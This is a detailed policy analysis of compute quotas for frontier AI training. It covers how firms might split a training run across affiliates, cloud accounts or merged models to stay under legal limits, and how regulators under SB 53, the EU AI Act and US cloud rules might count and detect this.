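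SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Even if the first reading is right about the model, the second firm used only 10^26 itself. The five firms could therefore produce a frontier model without any of them being a frontier developer, and SB 53 places its duties on developers.

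The state would have two replies. First, the definition of the developer refers back to the specifications for the model, so the original run's compute arguably counts too. Second, the first firm initiated the training, so if it planned and paid for all of it, it arguably intended to use all 5×10^26 operations. The second reply seems stronger, but the state would have to prove the plan existed. On the text alone, the better reading is probably that the model's count includes all the compute, while the developer's count includes only the compute that firm used itself.

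No agency can easily settle the question. Changes that narrowed the bill removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation, according to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations to the legislature on whether to update terms such as "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

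*More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, raised the opposite concern, that the state might fine an original developer for changes someone else made. It proposed adding a sentence saying that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new obligations for the original developer. That would be fair to a firm that sells a model and has no control over later changes. Under a quota, it would also protect the first of several firms that planned to train a model in turn, provided the others stayed just outside the definition of an affiliate.

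SB 1047, the earlier California bill, had a separate threshold for modified models. Fine-tuning a covered model with 3×10^25 operations or more created a new covered model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, fine-tuning meant adjusting the weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data, which describes the training done by every firm after the first. But this threshold applied only if the starting model was already covered, which required more than 10^26 operations, so it would not have applied to the second firm if the first had stopped at 10^26.

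### The EU's count and its one-third rule

The EU's AI Act also does not specify when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to fill this gap. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

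The guidelines have one rule for counting compute and another for deciding who is responsible for the model. The count toward the 10^25 threshold is cumulative and covers pre-training, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before release, including some synthetic data generation. If a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce them also counts. The fifth firm in the relay would therefore report 5×10^26 FLOP if it had to report.

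In the EU, the firm that receives the model has to report only if it is the model's "provider". Anything the original provider does to the model after the large pre-training run starts, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. An independent firm that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

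The words "on its behalf" could stop many relays. If the first firm directs the others, all five legs belong to one model with one provider, and the one-third test does not apply because the other firms are not independent modifiers. The European Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. It also expects the coordinator of a consortium usually to be the provider of the consortium's model. A regulator would still need evidence of the arrangement but would not need to show that any firm owns shares in another.

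Between independent firms, the two rules leave a gap. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. But the second firm added only 22% of the original compute, so it probably isn't a provider, and the first firm never crossed the threshold. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a test that would have covered this case. A firm that knew, or should have known, the original model's compute would have had to add its own and take on the systemic-risk duties if the sum passed the threshold. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's risks. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines does not contain this test.

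Another weak point is that the guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications by one firm add up towards the one-third threshold, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The law firm advises companies to keep a running total anyway, because the guidelines otherwise stress cumulative compute and the model's whole life cycle. It is even less clear whether modifications by a chain of firms add up.

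Enforcement of the EU rules began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to model providers to 24 August. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still included the one-third rule in April. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the EU amended the Act during the year, so anyone who borrows the rule should check it against the amended law.

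### Five firms under three rules

Suppose each of the five firms has a quota of 10^26 FLOP and uses all of it on the same model. A drafter could choose among three rules.

Under an own-compute rule, the regulator counts only the operations a firm performs itself toward that firm's quota. Under a one-third rule, the regulator counts a model's total compute toward the quota of any firm that adds more than a third of the compute already used to train it. For other firms, it counts only the compute they add. This adapts the EU rule, which has no quota and limits some of a new provider's duties to the modification. Under a full-history rule, the regulator counts the model's total compute, past and new, toward the quota of any firm that trains it further.

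The table shows the compute counted against each firm, in units of 10^26 FLOP, if the relay runs to the end even when a firm breaches its limit. Any figure above 1 is a breach.

| Firm | Model after its leg | Added to what it received | Own-compute rule | One-third rule | Full-history rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 100% | 1 | 2 (breach) | 2 (breach) |
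| Third | 3 | 50% | 1 | 3 (breach) | 3 (breach) |
| Fourth | 4 | 33.3% | 1 | 1 | 4 (breach) |
| Fifth | 5 | 25% | 1 | 1 | 5 (breach) |

No firm breaches the own-compute rule, and the developer gets the full model. Under the full-history rule, the second firm breaches its quota with the first operation it adds. The one-third rule takes effect later, when the second firm has added 3.3×10^25 FLOP, about 24 days into its 73-day leg. That rule applies only when a firm adds more than a third of the compute already used. The fourth firm adds exactly a third and the fifth adds a quarter, so the fifth complies even though its finished model took five times its quota to train.

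A relay designed around the one-third rule would need only two more firms. Each firm after the first adds a third of the compute already used, so the total grows from 1 to 1.33, 1.78, 2.37 and 3.16. A third of 3.16 is more than the quota of 1, so the quota then becomes the tighter limit. The sixth firm brings the total to 4.16 and the seventh can reach 5. No firm exceeds its quota or adds more than a third. The rule gives almost no protection against a relay, because the permitted addition grows with the model.

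Counting successive firms' additions together would do much more to prevent the relay than lowering the percentage at which they count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend counting fine-tuning towards American compute thresholds once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base the figure on a finding that fine-tuning measurably improves a language model's performance, by about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. If a quota applied the 15% test to each firm separately, the relay would need thirteen firms. But Pistillo and Villalobos would also count additions that together exceed 15%. Under that rule, once the second firm had added 15%, any training by the third would take the total above 15%.

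The full-history rule works against the relay, but it also caps each model's total compute. If a model's past compute counts in every later year, even a firm that trains alone cannot add to last year's 10^26 FLOP model when its quota renews, and no model can exceed 10^26 FLOP unless the regulator raises the ceiling. That suits a law meant to limit the size of models. A drafter who only wants to limit each developer's yearly use could count inherited compute toward a firm's quota, but not the firm's own work in earlier years.

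The rule can also count the same compute several times. Suppose five independent laboratories in turn each add 2×10^25 FLOP to a shared model. The rule counts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 times 10^25 FLOP against their respective quotas, or 3×10^26 in total, for a model that took 10^26. No laboratory exceeds its quota, but the last has nothing left for its other projects. Counting only each laboratory's own share against its quota, and separately limiting the model's total, would avoid this.

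### Models that anyone can download

The full-history rule would be hardest on firms that build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. A small company might adapt three such models for hospitals, each trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, and add 10^22 FLOP to each. Its own training would use 0.03% of a 10^26 FLOP quota, but the rule would count 1.2×10^26 FLOP against it, so the company would break the law. If an open model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, no licensee could legally fine-tune it.

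*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) favours a simpler count that covers only the large pre-training run, partly because measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. This is sensible for a reporting threshold, because a model that has crossed it usually stays above it. Under a quota, a firm that took over a partly trained model would call its own share of the training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. The compute counted against the second firm's quota would therefore depend largely on what it called its work.

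*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) offers a better answer to the objection. It proposes counting all the compute a developer uses through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, but leaving out the compute behind open resources that it gets for free from others. The paper argues that reliable figures for open models are often impossible to find, and that a developer gains no ability that others lack by downloading a model available to everyone. Under this rule, the hospital company's total would fall to 3×10^22 FLOP. The totals for the five firms in the relay would not fall, because they pass the weights privately.

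A developer could exploit the exclusion by publishing a half-trained model and then resuming work on it without counting the earlier training. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count a resource if the same developer released it shortly before the new project began, for example within six months. They also define a developer broadly enough to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so firms with a contract between them could not split a project by publishing checkpoints for one another.

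An informal understanding would escape that definition. The first firm publishes its model, and the second downloads it, trains it further and publishes the result, without either signing anything. The commercial deterrent is that every rival can download the same files. After four public legs, anyone with an unused quota can take the 4×10^26 model and do the fifth leg alone, so a developer that wants a lead over its competitors gains little. But if the quota exists because large models are dangerous, an open relay is worse than a private one, because it still produces the large model and also gives everyone a copy of its predecessor.

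The exclusion therefore suits a quota meant to keep companies level better than one meant to limit what models can do. Casper and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They note that even modest further work on a very capable open model can change its abilities substantially, and that regulators may want to treat such cases separately, but they leave the details to others. One option is to exclude open weights only up to a fixed amount of past compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, and count anything above it. The hospital company could still do its work. An open relay would stop at the second firm, because any firm that continued from a 2×10^26 FLOP model would start with its quota used up.

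The EU's cumulative count excludes the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, but not the compute used to train publicly available weights. Small firms instead rely on the one-third rule, which the European Commission describes as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

### The records a full-history rule needs

A regulator can count the weights in a model's file but cannot tell from them how long the firms trained the model. A model with two trillion weights has used 10^26 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion tokens and 5×10^26 after 42 trillion, but the file is the same size at both points.

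Each set of weights needs a written record that travels with it. For each leg of training, the record should name the firm responsible and give the dates, place and compute. The European Commission accepts a compute estimate based on hardware use, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. It also accepts a count of operations based on the model's design. A quota regulator could ask for both, since a large difference between them would need explaining. The record should also contain a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of each leg. If the fingerprint at the end of one leg differs from the one at the start of the next, someone has trained or altered the model in between.

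The regulator would also need the terms of each transfer and, for an open model, the date and place of release. Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemized reports that justify every estimate and exemption, so that an auditor can check them. Contracts can support this reporting. Orrick advises companies that license out their models to require prompt reports of modifications, rights of audit and enough documentation to meet their own legal duties. In a relay, the seller must also give its figures to the receiving firm, which needs them to know how much of its own quota is left.

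When a firm modifies a model and can't find out how much compute was used to train the original, the EU substitutes a fixed figure, and a quota could do the same. If that figure is low, firms have a reason to lose their records. A stricter rule would presume that privately acquired weights with no compute records have already used a full quota, unless the firm shows otherwise. Open models would need a more lenient presumption, perhaps based on public estimates.

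Accuracy matters more for a quota than for a threshold. The European Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so a firm that declares 10^26 FLOP may have used 1.3×10^26. If all five firms in a relay understated their compute by that much, the errors would add up to 1.5×10^26, or one and a half quotas. Metered logs from the data centre would narrow the margin. They would also help expose a simpler evasion, in which the second firm omits the first firm's work and declares that it trained the model from scratch. The second firm's log would show a model that performed well from the start, whereas a new model begins with high error. The firm could leave those entries out of its declaration, so the regulator would want the log, or at least the record of chips and hours, from the company that owns the machines.

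## One run spread over several cloud accounts: a proposed way to detect it

When a developer rents chips from several cloud companies, each company's log covers only part of the training. Suppose the developer in the running example has one licence, with a quota of 10^26 FLOP, and rents 8,000 H100s for a year from each of five cloud companies. Each company sees a customer that uses about 10^26 FLOP, which the quota allows. The developer has used 5×10^26 FLOP in total, but nobody else knows this until someone adds up the five accounts.

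The developer doesn't need any affiliates to split a run across cloud accounts. If it uses the accounts in turn, the model loses almost no quality, as in a relay between firms. If it trains on all of them at once, the machines have to exchange updates often enough over long distances, or the model gets worse.

In a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect both versions and conclude that it is probably feasible. They wrote it for reporting thresholds, such as the 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order, so a quota regulator would have to change parts of the method.

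### The comparison with bank deposits

The term "structuring" comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid this. Banks must therefore add up a person's cash deposits over a day. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is an offence even if the money was earned legally. A compute regulator could copy both rules, aggregating usage for every developer and penalising those who split runs on purpose.

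Split training runs are in one respect easier to detect than split bank deposits. Five deposits of $9,000 add up to $45,000 without any contact between them, but five training jobs must exchange weights or updates to produce one good model. A regulator can therefore look for those exchanges as well as the amount of compute each job uses.

Seferis and Fist distinguish between successive jobs, where each account continues training from the previous account's weights, and parallel jobs, where the accounts train copies of one model at the same time. They consider successive jobs the easiest and cheapest option for a developer, because they require almost no changes beyond the paperwork.

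They also discuss developers who go beyond splitting a run and disguise training as another kind of computing. They argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs, so limits on these three quantities should still catch it.

### What the method assumes

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions, several of which come from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). One is that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model, because the equipment costs so much. Another is that these companies can record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, how fast data moves between the machines, and how much data enters and leaves the data centre. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance. Providers do not need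 to read the customer's code or data to collect it.

The next two assumptions are that cloud companies know who their customers are and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist suggest that the reports could contain customer identifiers instead of legal names. They expect the difficulty to be political, because the United States, the European Union and China would all have to take part.

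Finally, they assume that the developer is in a hurry. A training run typically lasts about 100 days, and they put the maximum at around 18 months. They count the method as a success if it forces an evader to take three years or more, because the state of the art will have moved on by then. Allowing such slow runs matters less under a yearly quota, since a developer who spreads a run over three years would have three years' quota to use on it.

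The figure of ten providers looks doubtful in 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. At 2.25×10^15 operations per second each and 40% use, those chips can do about 4×10^26 FLOP of training in a year, four times the example quota. A Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in an Indonesian data centre, enough for roughly 6.5×10^25 FLOP a year. Seferis and Fist say that the precise number of providers isn't important, and their method's arithmetic does work with any number. But training at a provider that doesn't report goes uncounted, and signing up fifty companies is harder than signing up nine.

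### Flagging a single job

The method has two algorithms. The first sorts each job into "training", "potentially training" or "non-training", as follows:

1. Look up the customer's identity and ask what the job is for. If the customer declares training, classify it as training and stop.
2. Otherwise, work out the job's total operations, its speed (total operations divided by duration) and the bandwidth between its machines.
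3. Compare each figure with a limit. If all three reach their limits, the job is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training". If none does, it is "non-training".

The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because each piece of a split run is smaller than the whole. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24. They would set the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years, and base the bandwidth limit on the fast connections used in modern AI clusters.

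The speed limit is the main safeguard against a developer who cuts a run into short pieces. Three years is about 9.5×10^7 seconds, so 10^26 operations over three years comes to about 10^18 per second. The limit therefore equals the output of about 1,000 H100s at full 16-bit speed.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a year, on 8,000 H100s, without triggering a report. The algorithm counts "theoretical" operations, presumably what the chips could do at full speed, so the 8,000 chips would reach 10^24 in about 35 hours. Splitting the year into about 250 pieces of that length would keep each piece within the size limit, but every piece would run at nearly eight times the speed limit, so the algorithm would flag them all. With only 1,000 chips, the developer would stay within the speed limit, but real training gets about 40% of full speed, so the run would take around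 eight years.

Theoretical operations are a sensible basis for an alarm that helps the regulator decide where to look, but they are too crude for a quota. A licensee that used exactly 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed would appear to have used 2.5×10^26. To apply the quota, the regulator would need the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, which the European Commission's formula already includes.

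### Adding jobs together

The second algorithm takes one customer and all the jobs that the first has flagged as possible training. It goes through every time interval between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest, and makes three checks in each:

1. Take the jobs that follow one another and add up their operations. If the sum reaches the legal threshold, or the sum divided by the time reaches the speed limit, mark the customer for inspection.
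2. Take the jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. Add up their operations and apply the same two tests.
3. Combine the successive and parallel jobs that exchange data, and test the total again.

Because the algorithm tries every interval, a developer can't lower its average speed by leaving long gaps between jobs. Taken literally, the algorithm also tries every possible subset of jobs, and a customer with 50 flagged jobs has about 10^15 subsets. A program doesn't need to check them all, because the size test depends only on the largest sum and there are quick ways to find it.

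The parallel check covers a developer who divides the 8,000 chips among eight accounts. Each account has about 1,000 H100s, just under the speed limit, and after a year each has done only an eighth of the work. However, the eight groups are training one model and have to exchange updates. The algorithm adds their speeds together and gets nearly eight times the limit.

Seferis and Fist would link two jobs if they exchange more than a set amount of data. To set that limit, they would multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in a run, then lower the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes. If the developer updates it 500,000 times, each group would send about 2 million terabytes in ordinary training, and dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 2,000 terabytes. A training method that communicates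 500 times less would still exceed the limit, at 4,000 terabytes, but one that communicates 5,000 times less would stay under it, at 400.

The regulator could lower the limit, but a limit much below 200 terabytes would also link customers who had merely copied a large dataset. The 42 trillion tokens used to train such a model take up about 170 terabytes at four bytes each. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if developers can train the parts of a model with almost no communication, for example by training "experts" separately and combining them at the end. When they wrote, nobody had shown this to work at frontier scale. If it did, they think regulators might need evidence from the chips.

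This failure matters much less for a quota than for a reporting threshold. To enforce a threshold, the regulator must show that two jobs belong to one run, because two separate runs of 6×10^25 FLOP are both legal. But the same two jobs exceed a quota of 10^26 FLOP even if they are unrelated, so a regulator that knows all the jobs belong to one licensee can skip the data check and add up their compute.

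The regulator could also use the speed test as an early warning. A licensee that spreads its quota evenly over the year averages about 3.2×10^18 operations per second. One that trains on 40,000 H100s runs at five times that rate and will use up its quota in 73 days, so the regulator could ask about its plans in the first week. The regulator shouldn't impose a penalty at that point, because a licensee may prefer one short, intense run to a year of steady work.

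### Affiliates and private data centres

The algorithm doesn't apply the data check between different customers, where a quota regulator needs it most. It starts from one customer's identity and adds up only that customer's jobs. If the developer sets up five firms, each with its own licence and cloud account, the regulator sees five customers, each using the 8,000 H100s it is entitled to. The first algorithm would flag every job, but an inspector would find a licensed firm training within its quota, and the regulator would close the case.

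One remedy is to group customers by owner before adding up their jobs. This requires a register of who controls each licensee, which would raise the same problems with ownership percentages and control tests that export law has run into. It is also hard to combine with the proposal to report identifiers instead of names. If each cloud company made up its own identifiers, the regulator couldn't recognize one firm at two cloud companies, let alone two firms with one owner. The regulator could recognize the same firm across cloud companies if it issued an identifier with each licence and required every cloud company to use it. It could then keep the ownership register itself, so the cloud companies would not need to see it.

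The other remedy is to run the data check across customers. If two firms with no declared connection exchange thousands of terabytes while both are training, the regulator has a reason to ask why, even if it knows nothing about their shareholders. The check would also flag the three laboratories that openly pool their quotas, but they could easily explain why. It would probably miss a relay between two firms, because the first firm sends the weights and running averages only once, and for a two-trillion-weight model these come to a few tens of terabytes, far below a limit of 2,000 terabytes. The regulator would have to rely on the written record that goes with the weights.

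When a developer owns its data centres, there is no separate cloud company to report its use to the regulator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists this as a main weakness of providers' records, along with the fact that nobody adds them up across companies. The gap is serious for a quota because the developers most likely to reach the ceiling are among those that run their own machines. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as a provider to itself, so that it couldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. The company would then have a duty to report, but the regulator would need outside auditors or meters to check its figures, since no independent provider could confirm them.

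### The missing experiment

Seferis and Fist support their conclusion only with argument. They did not run the algorithms on real or simulated jobs, and they give no numerical values for the speed, bandwidth and data limits. So we don't know how many split runs the method would miss or how many innocent customers it would flag.

Many innocent customers could exceed the speed limit. A company that serves a public chatbot from 5,000 H100s exceeds it all the time without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect only a few companies to work at this scale. That expectation was more plausible when a cluster of 1,000 H100s was unusual.

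Better classification of jobs would help. Ansari cites experiments in which classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power draw and network activity. Nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to evade detection, and accuracy falls when a run extends over several providers. Even at 95% accuracy, many alarms would be false if most large jobs are not training. Suppose cloud companies host 1,000 large jobs in a month and 50 of them are training. A classifier that is right 95% of the time for both kinds would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others, so half of its alarms would be false.

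A quota regulator could avoid some of this by asking customers to prove that their work isn't training. Any customer above a certain number of chip-hours would have to hold a licence and count the work against its quota, or explain what else the chips were doing. False alarms would still take up somebody's time, but that would be a small expense for a company that spends millions on computing.

### What network traffic can reveal

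Seferis and Fist are confident that data traffic can reveal a split run. They argue that a frontier-scale run would exchange a noticeable amount of data even after a thousandfold reduction in communication, and that a training job normally has little reason to exchange data with the outside world. By contrast, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers monitoring traffic across the internet at large likely ineffective against a determined developer, and expects more from tracking chips and rewarding whistleblowers.

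Much of this disagreement comes from their different settings. Rahman considers a developer that keeps its own chips at many small, unregistered sites. An internet provider that serves one of these sites sees encrypted data leaving a building and has little idea what machines are inside. A cloud company owns the machines, so it knows how many chips the customer has rented, how heavily they are being used, how they are connected and who pays, and it can compare this with the traffic. A large flow of data that would mean nothing to the internet provider looks much more suspicious to a cloud company that can see it comes from 8,000 chips that have been running at full load for a month.

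Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, take a position between the two. They think the volume of data and the addresses it goes to might expose parallel jobs, but that detection will be hard unless cloud companies share information. They also say that work on customer identification and monitoring is too slow to keep up.

Rahman's scepticism seems justified for chips outside the cloud, and inside it traffic is probably useful but not sufficient. A quota should therefore take its basic count from the chip-hours on each customer's account, which give the regulator a total even if the traffic reveals nothing. Traffic can then help to link accounts whose holders claim to be unrelated.

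### What American cloud companies must do in 2026

Cloud providers in the United States have to identify their customers only in limited cases, although Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to do this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a general rule. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report transactions that could result in the training of large AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025, and *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 guide from the identity-check vendor VOVE ID, treats the final version as yet to come. Even if finalized, the rule would not cover an American developer that splits its work among American cloud companies. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic customers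 who use computing on the scale of frontier AI.

The existing duties come from export licences for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of some sales to China and Macau. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include customer identification and safeguards on remote access. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is in one of them. This list comes close to the customer list a quota regulator would want, but it covers only chips sold under these licences.

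The November 2026 rule on remote access, which sets a limit of 12 million TPP for customers with a parent company in China or another embargoed country, covers more data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule adds licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, where Chinese companies have rented or bought many of their chips. An operator can hardly comply without finding out who its large customers' parent companies are, but it doesn't have to share this information with other cloud companies.

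Congress has considered going further. The Remote Access Security Act would treat renting a chip as an export, so that BIS could require cloud companies to check their customers. The bill had passed the House by May 2026. Tan wrote that month that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, although they have the technical means to do so. The Cloud Security Act, which followed in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Enforcing a quota requires routine totals for every large customer, so these voluntary reports would be of little use.

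A simpler duty would work better for a quota. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which each provider keeps a running total of a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at code or data. If every account carried a licence number, the regulator could add up the totals from all providers each month. In the running example, each of the five cloud companies would report about 8×10^24 FLOP for the first month. The sum would be about 4×10^25 FLOP, or 40% of the year's quota, and at that rate the developer would have to stop in the third month.

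If the developer used five firms instead, the regulator would also need their owners' names, and may have to collect them itself. According to the compliance company Encompass, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau permanently ended its beneficial ownership reporting in August 2026. A quota law could require each licensee to disclose its owners as a condition of the licence, and to report changes before its next large job begins.

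## Merging separately trained models: from Branch-Train-Merge to FlexOlmo

Seferis and Fist's check on data traffic would miss developers who use model merging, which means training parts of a model separately and combining them at the end. In the running example, five firms would each download the same starting model, train it alone for months and send back the result. For a model with two trillion weights, each firm would transfer about 4 terabytes in each direction.

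Whether this defeats a quota depends on how the merged model compares with one trained in a single run on the same total compute. In small experiments, the merged models did slightly better. But the example would use about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest of those experiments. Merging also seems to broaden what a model can do more than it improves any one ability.

### Three ways to combine models

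The simplest method is to average the weights. Each weight in the merged model is the mean of the corresponding weights in the original models. The merged model is the same size as one of the originals and takes the same amount of compute to run.

A second method keeps the separately trained models, or large parts of them, as "experts" inside a bigger model called a mixture of experts. A small network, the router, selects which experts process each token. Developers usually train the experts and the router together in one run, but in a merge, different firms train the experts and somebody adds the router afterwards. The merged model has more weights than any of the models it combines, and the compute needed to run it depends on how many experts the router selects for each token.

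The developer can also keep the models separate and average the probabilities they give each possible next token, weighting each model by how well its subject matches the text so far. If a maths model gives a token 60%, a law model gives it 20%, and the weights are three-quarters for maths and one-quarter for law, the combined probability is 50%. Both models have to run on every token.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also describes combining specialists by distillation, in which one new model learns from their outputs.

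### Why averaging needs a common starting model

A toy network with two units shows why averaging weights can fail. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two results. With weights of 1 and −1, the network outputs the absolute value of its input. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0, and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3. A network with weights of −1 and 1 does the same thing with the units' roles swapped. But averaging the two networks gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs zero.

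Suppose instead that two firms both start with weights of 1 and −1, and the correct output is 1.2 times the input's absolute value. One firm trains on positive inputs and changes its first weight to 1.2. The other trains on negative inputs and changes its second weight to −1.2. Averaging their networks gives weights of 1.1 and −1.1, which is better than the starting network for every input. However, the average keeps only half of what each firm learned, and if five firms each changed a different weight, it would keep only a fifth. More elaborate methods try to limit this loss, such as TIES-Merging, which drops some of the changes and combines only those that agree in sign, as *To Mix or To Merge* explains.

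Li, Gururangan and colleagues found in *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) that large networks have the same problem. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Ordinary models of the sizes they tested scored around 20. When they averaged specialists that had the same random starting weights but no shared training, perplexity rose into the thousands. Averaging worked best when the models had shared about 60% to 70% of their training.

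Routers are more tolerant of differences in starting point. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) trained three specialists from different checkpoints of the same base model, one of which had received four times as much training as another. The combined model still improved on the base by 9.4%, compared with 10.4% when all three started from the same checkpoint.

### Branch-Train-Merge and Branch-Train-MiX

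Li and colleagues spent half of their compute budget training one model on eight fields, including web text and court opinions. They then made eight copies and trained each on a different field. At the largest size, 1.3 billion weights per model, averaging the predictions of all eight gave a perplexity of 14.6 on sixteen test fields, compared with 16.3 for an ordinary model with the same training budget. The comparison favors merging, because the eight specialists have 10.4 billion weights in total.

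Plain weight averaging did worse than ordinary training, with a perplexity of 18.0 against 14.2 on the eight training fields. Perplexity improved to 13.4 when the researchers gave more weight to the specialists that best fitted the text, but this requires a different average for each field. Dividing the text by field was also essential. When the researchers split it among the eight copies at random, averaging the predictions gave 18.9 on the sixteen test fields, worse than the ordinary model's 16.3, so five firms could not simply cut a general dataset into five equal parts.

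In a later test, 64 small specialist models matched a larger ordinary model after 2,565 GPU-hours of training, while the ordinary model took 6,144. That would be an efficiency of about 240%, but the specialists had about 17 times as many weights in total. Each firm in the running example would use about 70 million GPU-hours, on much faster chips than the test used.

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) added a stage of joint training and a fairer comparison in *Branch-Train-MiX*. They started from Meta's Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights and trained three copies on maths, code and Wikipedia. They kept one type of layer from each copy and from the original model as experts, and averaged the remaining weights. They then trained the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

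The merged model averaged 47.9 across tests of maths, code, knowledge and reasoning, while an ordinary model trained on the same data averaged 44.5. A mixture of experts trained in a single run from the same starting model averaged 47.3 with about 9% more compute, and this is the comparison that matters for a quota. Merging therefore did slightly better than a single run of the same design.

The joint stage took 23% of the compute used after training the starting model. At that proportion, a group with 4.5×10^26 FLOP to use after training its starting model would need about 10^26 for the joint stage. One firm would have to hold all the specialists' weights and use roughly its whole quota on the merge.

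### FlexOlmo and equal-compute tests

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for joint training on everyone's data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, led the project, which aimed to let organizations contribute to a model without sharing their data. The researchers kept the experts' training data separate, but they had assembled all the datasets themselves to imitate private ones.

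The method has four steps:

1. The coordinator trains a public model, with 7 billion weights and a trillion tokens in the main experiment, and gives everyone a copy.
2. Each data owner builds a small mixture with two experts, both copied from the public model. It freezes one, together with the layers that all experts share, and trains the other on its own data.
3. Each owner also trains a list of numbers that helps the router recognize text suited to its expert.
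4. The coordinator puts the experts and these lists together. It can then tune the router briefly on public data.

Because each expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts work together when merged, even though they were never trained with each other. A version without this training averaged 38.8 on 24 tests, compared with 47.8 for the full method.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained a mixture of experts from the same public model on all the data together. With equal compute it scored 46.3, 1.5 points below the merged model. With twice the compute it scored 51.5. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between these two points, the merged model matched a joint run that used about 20% more compute after the public model was trained. Part of the 1.5-point gap may be noise, since the researchers used only 100 questions per subtask. Another explanation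 is that training the joint model takes about twice as much compute per token, so at equal compute it saw only half the data.

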